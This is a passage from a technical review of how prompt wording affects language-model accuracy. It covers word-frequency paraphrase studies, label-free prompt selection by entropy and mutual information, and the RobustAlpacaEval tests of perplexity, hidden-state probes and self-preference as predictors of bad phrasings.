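Hongyuan Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20 paraphrases of each item, ten with simpler, more common words and ten with more complex, less common ones. They kept the two with the highest and lowest word frequency. Three annotators compared these with the original, and the item stayed in the dataset only if all three were sure that the meanings matched. Of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 738 remained. The loss of the other 44% suggests that making words much rarer or more common often changes the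 meaning.

The table gives accuracy in percent with the rarest wording and then the commonest.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 60.7 → 68.7 | 63.6 → 71.5 | 80.5 → 88.8 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Common-sense questions | 67.5 → 69.7 | 70.4 → 72.4 | 75.3 → 77.0 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Choosing a software tool | 60.5 → 66.7 | 61.4 → 64.0 | 63.2 → 66.7 (Qwen2.5 14B) |

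The maths gains are substantial and persist in larger models. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, they ranged from 4.2 to 9 points, with a gain of 7.6 for the largest model. The tool results are less certain because they cover only 114 items, so DeepSeek-V3's gain amounts to three more correct choices.

The maths experiment also compares different wordings of the same question. Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version, it also solved the common one. DeepSeek-V3 therefore solved 59 problems only in the common wording and none only in the rare one. This result is much more relevant to a person with one question than a correlation between task averages. The lack of reversals is surprising, since chance alone would normally produce a few.

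Lu and colleagues scored only the most common and the rarest wording of each problem, so any of the other 18 paraphrases could have done worse than the rarest one. Low frequency would also be a poor predictor of failure, since DeepSeek-V3 solved 64% of the problems in their rarest wording. The wordings are also more extreme than most users would write, such as "two musical selections from the cinematic production" for "two songs from the movie".

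Frequency may not be the cause. GPT-4o-mini was told to make the rare versions more complex, and the rare maths problems had a reading level of grade 6.4, compared with 4.4 for the common ones. The paper's frequency statistics are also puzzling. In a set of 738 pairs, 198 of the supposedly high-frequency versions fall in the lowest frequency band, but only 73 of the low-frequency ones do. The table labels this set as translation, although 738 is the number of maths pairs.

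In translation from English, the common wording had a higher BLEU score for 99 of 100 languages with DeepSeek-V3 and 95 with GPT-4o-mini. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and the reference here translates the original sentence. A perfect translation of "musical selections from the cinematic production" would therefore lose points for not matching a translation of "songs from the movie". Scores on COMET, a learned metric that depends less on exact wording, were also higher for the common versions in nearly all of the 37 languages it covers. Sentence structure doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was still 4.8 BLEU points among pairs with equally deep grammatical trees.

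Of the three studies, *Adam's Law* has the most direct evidence on choosing among phrasings of one request, and it supports avoiding needlessly obscure words. FamiCom's high correlation mostly reflects difficulty, which rewording barely changes, and Wang and Shi's regression mostly reflects which inference the model has to make.

### Tests on newer models

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether the drop in probability caused by rare words leads to worse performance. It used generated pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with common, rare or very rare words, and checked which sentence in each pair a model assigned the higher probability. The models included Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Between the common and very rare sets, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, roughly a thirteenfold drop in probability, but the accuracy of the base models fell by only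 0.6 to 2.6 points.

The average loss is small, but some losses are large. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on one set of passive sentences fell by 15 points. A model can reliably reject "Splicers weren't flounced" only if it has learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which is visible in the word endings, mostly held up or improved. Rare words thus seem to reduce accuracy most when the answer depends on knowledge of those particular words, and a frequency score doesn't measure that dependence. However, the sentences weren't paraphrases of one another, and human annotators also struggled more with the ones containing rare words.

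Reasoning models seem less affected by familiarity. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task is, but still sometimes did worse on rare tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* reports that, across maths problems, perplexity and success rate had a Spearman correlation of −0.17 for Qwen3-4B and −0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B.

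Studies of other text properties have had mixed results. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) found that longer prompts did slightly worse on some tasks and slightly better on others. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, had more success by combining many features. They made 9,000 variants of a prompt that asks a model to sort software requirements into two classes, changing only the definitions of the classes. Features such as sentence length, word length and the density of conjunctions explained 38% to 42% of the variance in performance across five open models, while the variety of the vocabulary was irrelevant. But they scored each variant over 625 requirements, so the result applies to task-level instructions.

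## Choosing prompts from the model's answer probabilities

Unlike perplexity and word frequency, which describe the prompt itself, some methods use the model's answers. They run each candidate prompt on a batch of inputs and examine the answers without knowing which are right. This can work because bad classification prompts often skew the answers toward one label. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Yao Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put the same four worked examples in front of each film review and changed only their order. GPT models judged the reviews' sentiment with over 85% accuracy with some orders and close to chance with others. In most of the failures, the model gave one label far more often than the other.

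### Mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With two options, H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if each has half. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose the prompt with the highest mutual information between the inputs X and the model's answers Y:

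I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities after averaging them over all inputs. It is high if the model uses all the options about equally. H(Y|X) is the average of the entropies computed separately for each input, and it is low if the model is confident about each one.

Suppose there are four reviews, of which the first two are positive, and four prompts give these invented probabilities for "positive":

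| Prompt | Probability of "positive" | H(Y) | H(Y given X) | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Hesitant | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Confident | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Reversed | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0% |

The one-sided prompt always produces "positive" with certainty, so its answers carry no information about the reviews and it scores zero. The confident prompt scores high because its answers are both definite and balanced. Mutual information measures how strongly the answers depend on the input, not whether they are correct. The reversed prompt therefore scores as high as the confident one even though it gets every review wrong, while the hesitant prompt gets every review right and scores almost zero.

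Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect the method to work anyway because they believe GPT-3 is fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. If so, a prompt that makes the model more confident should also tend to make it more accurate.

They tested this on eight datasets, with 20 prompts and 500 inputs for each. On the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, choosing by mutual information gave an above-average prompt on every dataset and the best one on three. On average, the chosen prompt closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. The results were less reliable on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Hardly any prompt beat chance on these tasks, except on COPA with the largest model.

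The method also needs very little data. Two unlabelled inputs were enough to choose a prompt that performed well above average. With so few examples, choosing by mutual information worked better than choosing by labelled accuracy, although accuracy often worked better when there were more examples.

### Global and local entropy

Yao Lu and colleagues had already proposed two simpler scores. For global entropy, they take the model's top answer to each input, calculate each label's share of those answers, and compute the entropy of the shares. This requires only the answers, so it also works when a model's probabilities aren't available. The one-sided prompt in the table has a global entropy of 0, and the other three have 1.

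Local entropy is the same quantity as H(Y|X). Yao Lu and colleagues prefer prompts with high local entropy because they reason that a model that is very confident about every input is probably malfunctioning, whereas Sorensen and colleagues want it to be low. In the table, the hesitant prompt would be chosen by local entropy, and the confident or reversed one by mutual information.

Both entropy scores helped small models substantially. On GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, orders chosen by local entropy beat the average order by 6.0 points across 11 tasks, and orders chosen by global entropy beat it by 7.6. On the largest GPT-3, the gain from local entropy was only 0.6 points. That model already averaged 93.9% on one of the film-review datasets, which left little room for improvement.

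### Agreement with other prompts

Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, choose a prompt by comparing its answers with those of other prompts. They first discard the prompts on which the model is least confident. For each input, they then combine the remaining prompts' answers, by majority vote or by averaging log probabilities, and treat the result as the correct label. They select the prompt whose answers match these labels most often.

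On T0, a model trained to follow prompts for many tasks, this raised average accuracy from 60.7% for a random prompt to 63.5%. Liao and colleagues also list nine prompts for RTE, a dataset for judging whether one text implies another. The two prompts that agreed least with the consensus were also the least accurate, at 73.3% and 75.8%, while the other seven scored 82% or more. On a small labelled validation set, the worst prompt tied for the highest score. This is a single example, but few results in this literature are about spotting bad prompts instead of picking good ones.

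The method depends on the majority being mostly right. When Liao and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with deliberately bad ones, selection still gained 4.1 points over a random pick. The gain fell to 0.5 points when they replaced 80%.

### The comparison by Yang and colleagues

Each method had done well in its inventors' own tests, but those tests used different tasks, prompts and models. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods under the same conditions, using 13 datasets with 100 prompts for each. The datasets covered tasks such as classifying sentiment and news topics, detecting irony and choosing the right ending for a story. The paper tested ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters and reported mainly on OPT 2.7B, since the others followed much the same pattern.

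They scored prompts by macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct) and recall (the share of inputs with that label that the model identifies). Macro F1 is the average over labels, and it penalizes prompts that lead the model to favor one label. For example, always answering "positive" on a balanced set of positive and negative inputs gives 50% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.33.

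Global entropy did best overall. The prompts it chose had an average macro F1 of 0.597, or 88% of the 0.680 reached by the best prompt for each dataset. But mutual information did best when some labels were more common than others. It did poorly when the options were whole sentences, because the original version uses only the first token of each option.

Low perplexity, the criterion behind SPELL, was one of the two worst selectors. It didn't come first on any dataset, and on average it did no better than a random prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reason may be their more varied formats, which let the input appear anywhere in the prompt, whereas Gonen and colleagues always put it first. The other poor selector was local entropy, which suggests that Sorensen and colleagues were right to treat confidence as a good sign.

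Global entropy can favor worse prompts when the true labels are unbalanced. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive. A prompt that classifies all of them correctly has a global entropy of 0.47. A prompt that mistakes 40 of the positive reviews for negative ones splits its answers evenly and gets a perfect score of 1, but its accuracy is 60%. Yang and colleagues left out datasets so unbalanced that always giving the most common label would score well. They had good reason to, because broken prompts can look competent on such datasets, but this also meant that they didn't test global entropy on its hardest cases.

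### One prompt per dataset or one per input

Most of these selectors choose one prompt for a whole dataset. Yang and colleagues also tested one, based on minimum description length, that chooses a prompt for each input. It picks the prompt with the lowest entropy on that input, meaning the one on which the model is most confident.

This comes closer to choosing a wording for a single request, and it performed about as well as global entropy. But it would always choose the one-sided prompt in the table, because that prompt has zero entropy on every review. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring each prompt on its global entropy minus its entropy on the given input. The first term penalises prompts that give the same answer to everything, and the second favours prompts that give a confident answer on that input. This raised macro F1 to 0.645, or 95% of the best single prompt's score.

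When Yang and colleagues repeated the selection with random sets of 50 prompts, choosing a prompt for each input gave more variable results than the best methods that choose one prompt per dataset. They measured only the final score over each dataset, so it is unknown how often the prompt that made the model more confident was the better of two for a given input.

### What calibration changes

A prompt that leans towards one label may still contain useful information. Suppose it gives "positive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 for the same four reviews. The model calls all four positive, but it is less sure about the two negative ones. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its average over all inputs:

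calibrated score = p(y | x, prompt) / average of p(y | x′, prompt) over all inputs x′

The averages here are 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative". For the first two reviews, the scores are 1.125 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". For the last two, they are 0.875 and 1.5, so their answers change to "negative" and all four answers are now right.

This correction improved more than half of the prompts on every dataset, and nearly all of the prompts on seven datasets. When Yang and colleagues used it both to choose prompts by mutual information and to produce the answers, macro F1 rose to 0.676, which is 99% of the best uncalibrated prompt's score and 97% of the best calibrated prompt's score. Using it only to choose the prompt made the results worse.

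So some prompts that look bad on these tasks have a bias that simple arithmetic can remove, without any rewording. Yao Lu and colleagues tried an earlier version of this calibration, which estimates the bias from empty inputs such as "N/A", and found that accuracy rose but still varied widely with the order of the examples.

The same bias occurs in diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that doesn't have to write from left to right. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested them on news classification and counted a setup as collapsed if at least 70% of the answers were the same label. Calibrating on a batch of inputs repaired 92% of 894 collapsed setups, while the "N/A" method repaired 5.5%.

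### The FUTE comparison

*Towards Unified Task Embeddings Across Multiple Models* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on larger models and added Self-Select, a selector that asks the model which prompt would work best. The paper used three sentiment datasets and three for natural language inference (NLI), where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 13 prompts, three of which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

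The paper's own method, FUTE, represents each combination of model and prompt as a vector that describes the task it performs. FUTE computes this vector by running the combination on 10,000 unrelated texts and training a small model on the outputs. It then uses labelled examples to make a similar vector for the target dataset, and chooses the prompt whose vector is closest. Using labelled examples gives FUTE an advantage over the other selectors.

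The table shows the performance, in percent, of the prompt each method chose. The last column is the average of the other six.

| Method | Sentiment: Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral | NLI: Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global entropy | 89.2 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 40.4 | 48.2 | 40.2 | 66.4 |
| FUTE (better version) | 89.2 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 37.0 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 66.3 |
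| Mutual information | 88.0 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 37.2 | 65.5 |
| Local entropy | 84.3 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| SPELL | 89.2 | 79.6 | 57.0 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 39.1 | 59.3 |
| Self-Select | 54.3 | 85.3 | 57.0 | 33.9 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 |
| Zero-label (majority vote) | 54.3 | 78.0 | 57.0 | 32.6 | 33.7 | 39.5 | 49.2 |

Global entropy needs no labels and does as well as FUTE on average. SPELL is inconsistent. It ties with global entropy on sentiment with Llama 2 13B, but on Mixtral it picks prompts that score 57% when much better ones were available.

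Self-Select did badly. On sentiment with Llama 2 13B, it chose prompts that scored 54.3%, close to chance, while the best available scored about 93%. These models were therefore poor at predicting which instructions would work well for them, at least when asked in this way. Cao and colleagues ran a separate test of choosing between two phrasings of one query.

Zero-label selection did even worse on average, though it had worked well on T0. This is probably because most of the prompts worked on T0, which was trained on many tasks written as prompts, while on Llama 2 and Mixtral enough of them failed in the same way to outvote the good ones. Yang and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

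### Tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared mutual information, the entropy scores and zero-label selection on current language models. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) recommends choosing prompts by mutual information, but its evidence is the 2022 experiment by Sorensen and colleagues.

Recent work tends to use the same signals for other purposes. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) takes a majority vote across wordings and trains the model to give the winning answer under all of them. In *How Confident Is the First Token?*, Chen, Ju and Qi (2026) use the entropy of the first answer token to choose worked examples and decide when to look up extra information. They warn that a model can be confident in a label merely because it is common, so they adjust entropy for how common each label is.

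*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of label-free selection. A language model judge compares the answers that two prompts produce for the same input, and the method keeps the prompt that beats the most rivals. With Llama 3.3 70B, this gave the best result on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. The paper compares the method with another judge-based method and some standard prompts, but not with any of the selectors above.

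The judge's ability limits this approach. On a task about geometric shapes, Llama was barely better than chance at telling which of two differing answers was right. After many rounds, the prompt its judgments ranked first out of 20 was still only about the sixth to eighth best. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a much better judge of the same task.

A few labels may help more than any of these scores. *AgentSSL* (2026) studied the related problem of choosing among machine-learning programs written by AI agents. Scores that used no labels were inconsistent across datasets, while methods that used 25 or fewer labels chose programs that performed much closer to the best one.

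### Open-ended answers and single requests

Most of these selectors assume a short list of possible answers. Sorensen and colleagues also included tasks where the answer could be any single word. With longer answers, a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing, so high entropy no longer implies uncertainty about the answer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) found that voting also works poorly on code and long reasoning, because two answers seldom match exactly.

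Semantic entropy solves part of this problem. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes the method as sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy over the groups. This restores a measure of confidence but requires generating several full answers for every prompt. It doesn't restore the measure of balance, because there is usually no reason to expect answers to open-ended questions to fall evenly into categories.

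Mutual information and global entropy can't rank prompts when there is only one input. The average of the answer probabilities over one input is just the probabilities for that input, so H(Y) equals H(Y|X) and mutual information is zero for every wording. Global entropy is also zero, since the one answer makes up 100% of the answers. Agreement with an ensemble becomes a vote among the phrasings of one question. It can separate the phrasings that match the most common answer from those that don't, but it can't rank them further, and the model has to answer all of them first.

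That leaves only the model's confidence under each wording. In the studies above, confidence was most useful alongside a check for balance, which identified prompts that made the model confidently wrong in the same way every time. That check needs a batch of inputs, so someone with only one question can't run it.

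## Four signals tested on single queries: the RobustAlpacaEval study

Cao and colleagues studied the case where a person has only one query. They built a benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, with eleven phrasings of each query, and tested whether four signals could identify the bad phrasings before the model answered. The signals were the prompt's perplexity, the probability of its least likely tokens, the model's hidden states, and the model's own preference between two prompts. None did much better than guessing.

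### The benchmark

The queries come from TinyAlpacaEval, a condensed, 100-query version of AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. They cover many kinds of request, including planning a week of exercise and judging whether an email is spam. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query. People then checked every paraphrase and revised any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

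In the example from Cao and colleagues' slides, the original query asks for "a daily exercise routine for Monday to Sunday" with a day of rest, and one paraphrase asks for "a seven-day workout plan with an interspersed rest day". On average, turning one phrasing of a query into another takes about 72 word changes (insertions, deletions or substitutions) per 100 words.

These requests have no answer key, so GPT-4 Turbo did the scoring. It compared each response with its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's was better. A score of 50 means the two responses are equally good. The table gives average scores over all cases. "Worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores among the eleven phrasings of each case.

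| Model | Original phrasing | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 19.07 |
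| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

All seven models are now outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the gap between the best and worst phrasings was large. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18 over all phrasings, 9.38 on the worst phrasing of each case and 54.86 on the best, which would make it look slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo.

That 45-point gap depends on how many phrasings Cao and colleagues tried. They recalculated it for every subset of the eleven, and the average gap was 16.33 points with two phrasings, 33.60 with five and 44.18 with ten. It was still growing slightly when they reached eleven.

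The scores for random pairs of phrasings are more relevant to a person deciding between two ways to ask. The better phrasing in a pair scored 37.34 on average and the worse one 21.01. Avoiding only the worst of the eleven phrasings and picking at random from the other ten would have helped much less, raising the average from 29.18 to 31.16.

Larger models vary less relative to their average score. The standard deviation as a fraction of that average falls from 0.68 for the smallest Llama to 0.53 for the largest, and from 0.77 for the smaller Gemma model to 0.61 for the larger. Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, because the standard deviation itself doesn't shrink with size, but a weak model that nearly always loses has little room to vary.

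The models seldom shared a worst prompt. The three Llama models had the same worst phrasing in 2% of cases, the two Gemma models in 13%, and all seven almost never. Kendall's W for the seven models' rankings was 0.238, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.11 between two models.

### An example, and what the scores measure

In one case, Llama-2-7B-chat had to judge from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. With the original phrasing, the model answered that it probably was, and the response scored 99.2. With a paraphrase that began "Examine the email topic to ascertain if it should be categorized as spam", the model answered that it was not, partly because of its good grammar and spelling, and the response scored 0.05.

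People had approved this paraphrase, but it may not mean exactly the same thing as the original. An email's subject is the line at the top, while its topic is what the email is about. A model that took "topic" literally could have started to assess an email it had never seen. But the paraphrase also put the label "Subject:" in front of the line, which should have made the task clearer. It's hard to tell from one example whether the model misread a word or would have been inconsistent anyway.

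The scoring also adds uncertainty, because each phrasing has a single score from one judge. Cao and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that their main aim was to build the benchmark and make a first assessment. Some of the gap between the best and worst scores is therefore probably noise, which no signal computed from the prompt could predict.

### Perplexity within each case

Gonen and colleagues found that prompts with low perplexity tend to score better on average over a whole task. To test whether this holds for single queries, Cao and colleagues took the eleven phrasings of each query and calculated the Pearson correlation between their perplexity and their scores. Since all eleven make the same request, the difficulty of the request can't produce the correlation. If low perplexity helped, most of the correlations would be negative.

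For the Llama models, perplexity correlated with performance positively about as often as negatively. About 45% of the correlations were weak or absent (below 0.3 in absolute value), and the rest were moderate (0.3 to 0.6) or strong (above 0.6). The Gemma and Mistral models gave similar results. Always choosing the phrasing with the lowest perplexity would have improved results on some queries and worsened them on roughly as many others.

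### How much correlation would chance produce?

With only eleven phrasings, two unrelated quantities can easily look related. Cao and colleagues don't say how often this would happen, but it is simple to work out. If perplexity has no connection with the score, the correlation over *n* phrasings averages zero and has a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1) = 1 / √10 ≈ 0.32

If the scores are also roughly normal, about 63% of cases would have a correlation below 0.3 in size, 32% between 0.3 and 0.6, and 5% above 0.6. More than a third of the cases would therefore seem to show a moderate or strong link by chance alone.

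About 55% of cases had a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction, compared with the 37% expected by chance. With 100 cases, the random error in that percentage is about 5 points, so an 18-point excess is unlikely to be luck. If the correlations follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is about 0.5, compared with the 0.32 expected by chance.

This suggests that perplexity is related to performance in many cases, but that the direction changes from one case to the next. This could plausibly happen if, for example, a model responds better whenever a phrasing states the length limit at the end. Low perplexity would go with high scores where those phrasings happen to be fluent, and with low scores where they happen to be stilted. Perplexity would not affect the scores in either case. It would only accompany the feature that does, as it partly did with the quotation marks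 in the translation prompts of the 2022 study.

This kind of link can't be used for prediction. To learn whether low perplexity is a good or bad sign for a particular query, someone would have to run and score several phrasings of it, and by then they would know which ones were bad.

The wide spread could also have arisen because GPT-4 wrote several of the eleven phrasings with nearly the same structure, while the calculation treats them all as independent. If these phrasings have similar perplexities and similar scores, a case contains fewer than eleven independent observations, and chance correlations will be larger. With five independent phrasings, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.5. The phrasings differ by many words, which is evidence against near-copies but not against a shared structure.

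The even split between positive and negative correlations doesn't completely rule out a small average benefit from low perplexity either. If the true average correlation were −0.1, about 58% of the correlations would be negative, which is hard to distinguish from half with 100 cases. But with a correlation that weak, perplexity would put only about 53% of pairs in the right order.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that small groups of paraphrases can be misleading. It tests whether features of the prompts given to models that grade other models' answers, such as length, syntax and choice of verb, explain how well the graders agree with one another. Within groups of five paraphrases, these features accounted for between 26% and 48% of the variation, but shuffling the feature labels at random gave the same percentages.

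### The least likely tokens

Min-K% Prob is more sensitive than perplexity to a few strange words in a long query. Its inventors designed it to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, on the theory that a text the model has seen should contain few very surprising tokens. To compute it:

1. Find the log probability of every token in the prompt.
2. Keep the lowest *k* percent.
3. Average them.

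A higher Min-K% Prob means that even the most surprising parts of the prompt are fairly familiar. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and rewording reduces one of these probabilities to 0.001. The perplexity rises from 10 to 15.8. With *k* set to 20, Min-K% Prob is the average of the two lowest log probabilities, and it falls from −2.3 to −4.6, as if both tokens had become ten times less likely.

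Cao and colleagues repeated their analysis with this measure and found weak positive correlations with performance that were not statistically significant. The familiarity hypothesis does predict a positive correlation, and the lack of significance means little for any one case, because a correlation over eleven phrasings must be above 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. Even so, a correlation this weak would rarely help anyone choose between two phrasings. The result also makes it less likely that perplexity failed only because averaging hid a few rare words.

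### Hidden states

Both of these measures reduce the prompt to one number. The model's hidden states contain far more information, including any representation of the request's meaning. Cao and colleagues used two methods to look for signs of prompt quality in these states.

Cao and colleagues first plotted the hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the top two directions, so that each hidden state became a point on a flat chart, and shaded each point by how well Llama-2-7B-chat did on that phrasing compared with the other ten. The good and bad phrasings were not visibly separated.

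The plot is weak evidence. A request for an exercise plan and a question about spam differ much more than two versions of the same request, so the directions of greatest variation probably reflect what each query is about. Information about the quality of a phrasing could lie in a direction with less variation and not show up in the plot.

A probe trained on the scores can find such a direction. Cao and colleagues trained a neural network with three layers to read a prompt's hidden state and output a number *r*, its estimate of the prompt's quality. They trained it on pairs of phrasings of the same query, using the standard loss for reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses:

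loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the probe gives the better phrasing a 2 and the worse one a 1, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If it gives both the same number, the loss is 0.69. If it gives the better phrasing a 1 and the worse one a 2, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible.

This design avoids confounding by query difficulty. If the probe lowers its estimates for both phrasings of a hard query by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does the loss. The probe can improve only by distinguishing between phrasings of the same query.

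Eleven phrasings make 55 pairs per case. Cao and colleagues divided them into training and test data in two ways, both in a ratio of three to one:

- **By phrasing.** The probe trains on about eight phrasings of every query and is tested on the other three. With 100 cases, this gives roughly 2,800 training pairs and 300 test pairs.
- **By case.** The probe trains on all the phrasings of 75 queries and is tested on 25 new ones, which gives 4,125 training pairs and 1,375 test pairs.

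The probe's pairwise accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance in both tests. The test by phrasing should be easier, because the probe has already been trained on other phrasings of the same query.

### Could a better probe have worked?

The training data was small for such a flexible probe. The 4,125 pairs in the split by case come from only 825 prompts, while each hidden state of Llama-2-7B-chat has 4,096 values. A network with so many inputs can memorise which of those prompts did well without learning anything that applies to new ones.

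The test sets were also small. Random guessing would usually score within about 5 points of 50% on 25 new cases, and within about 6 points in the split by phrasing. This probe is therefore unlikely to have been right 60% of the time, but the experiment couldn't have reliably detected an accuracy of 54%.

Cao and colleagues also report the probe's accuracy for only one of the weaker models. The preference test below suggests that the probe might have done better on a larger model. In that test, Llama-2-70B-chat's preferences slightly predicted which prompts would work well for it, so its hidden states presumably contained some information about this.

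A more basic limitation is that the probe estimated the quality of each phrasing from that phrasing's hidden state alone, so it couldn't measure how far a paraphrase had moved from the original query. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) later found that this distance is related to how much the worst paraphrase lowers performance.

The scores in the table also suggest that the original phrasing matters. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the original scored 25.61, while the ten paraphrases averaged 18.91. Five of the seven models did better on the original than on the average phrasing, though ChatGPT and the larger Gemma did worse. For the model that Cao and colleagues probed, keeping the user's own phrasing would have worked better than any signal they tested on it.

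### Asking the model which prompt it prefers

For the last test, Cao and colleagues showed a model two phrasings of a query and asked which would lead to a more helpful, accurate and comprehensive response from it. They counted the choice as correct if the model had scored higher on that phrasing. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first for all pairs of phrasings and then for only the best and worst phrasings of each query.

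| Pairs compared | ChatGPT | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat | Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50.16 | 50.05 | 49.84 | 53.02 |
| Best against worst | 51.00 | 49.73 | 50.57 | 58.92 |

The best and worst phrasings should be easy to tell apart. For Llama-2-70B-chat, they differed by 45 points on average, yet the model still chose the worse one about 41% of the time. The other three models performed at chance even on this comparison.

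Cao and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders because models often favour an option for its position. This stops position bias from raising or lowering the accuracy, but it can also hide a model's ability to recognise the better prompt. A model that always picks the first prompt is right exactly once per pair and scores 50%. The results near 50% could therefore come from models that couldn't tell the prompts apart or from models that mostly responded to position. Comparing the probabilities that a model gave to each choice in the two orders might have revealed a weak preference hidden by position bias.

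Llama-2-70B-chat's 53.02% accuracy is only slightly above chance but probably not luck, since random guessing over this many pairs would usually land within about 2 points of 50%. Such a small margin would have little practical value. If the model were equally accurate on large and small score differences, letting it choose between two random phrasings would raise its average score from 29.18 to about 29.7, while always choosing the better one would raise it to 37.34.

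Letting the models rewrite the prompts was much worse than letting them choose. Cao and colleagues asked each Llama model to reword every query in the way it preferred and then answer its own version. The average score of Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 29.18 to 15.65, and the two smaller models lost more than half their scores. This doesn't directly measure how well the models judge prompts, because rewriting is a different skill and the new versions may have lost part of the request. But it shows that the models' preferences were not a safe guide to better phrasing.

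### Combining the phrasings

Cao and colleagues also tried a method that avoids the worst prompt without identifying it. The model reads all eleven phrasings and writes a single response, choosing each token from the average of the eleven sets of next-token probabilities.

For Llama-2-70B-chat, this response scored 31.36, far above the 9.38 for the worst phrasing and slightly above the average of 29.18. Llama-2-7B-chat also did better than its average, but Llama-2-13B-chat scored 17.26, below its average of 23.97. Cao and colleagues recommend the method where the worst outcome matters most, though it takes several times as much computation.

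All three models scored higher on average when they answered the query as first written than when they used this method, by 0.9 points for the largest model and 10.2 for the middle-sized one. The method still helps users whose original phrasing is bad.

### Newer models

No study appears to have repeated all four tests on newer models. Some studies have measured how much paraphrasing affects these models, which at least shows whether there is still variation to predict.

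Fu and Barez ran RobustAlpacaEval on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Llama scored 1.44 on its worst phrasings and 47.24 on its best, while Mistral scored 0.01 and 43.62. These gaps are as wide as the older ones, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Fu and Barez fine-tuned both models on a set of preferred responses and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

*Hallucination-R1* tests a stronger model, GPT-5, on factual questions. It tries up to five paraphrases of each question that a model answers correctly in its original form. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 failed on a single paraphrase 9.9% of the time, and on at least one of five for 26.0% of the questions. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 34.8% and 71.1%.

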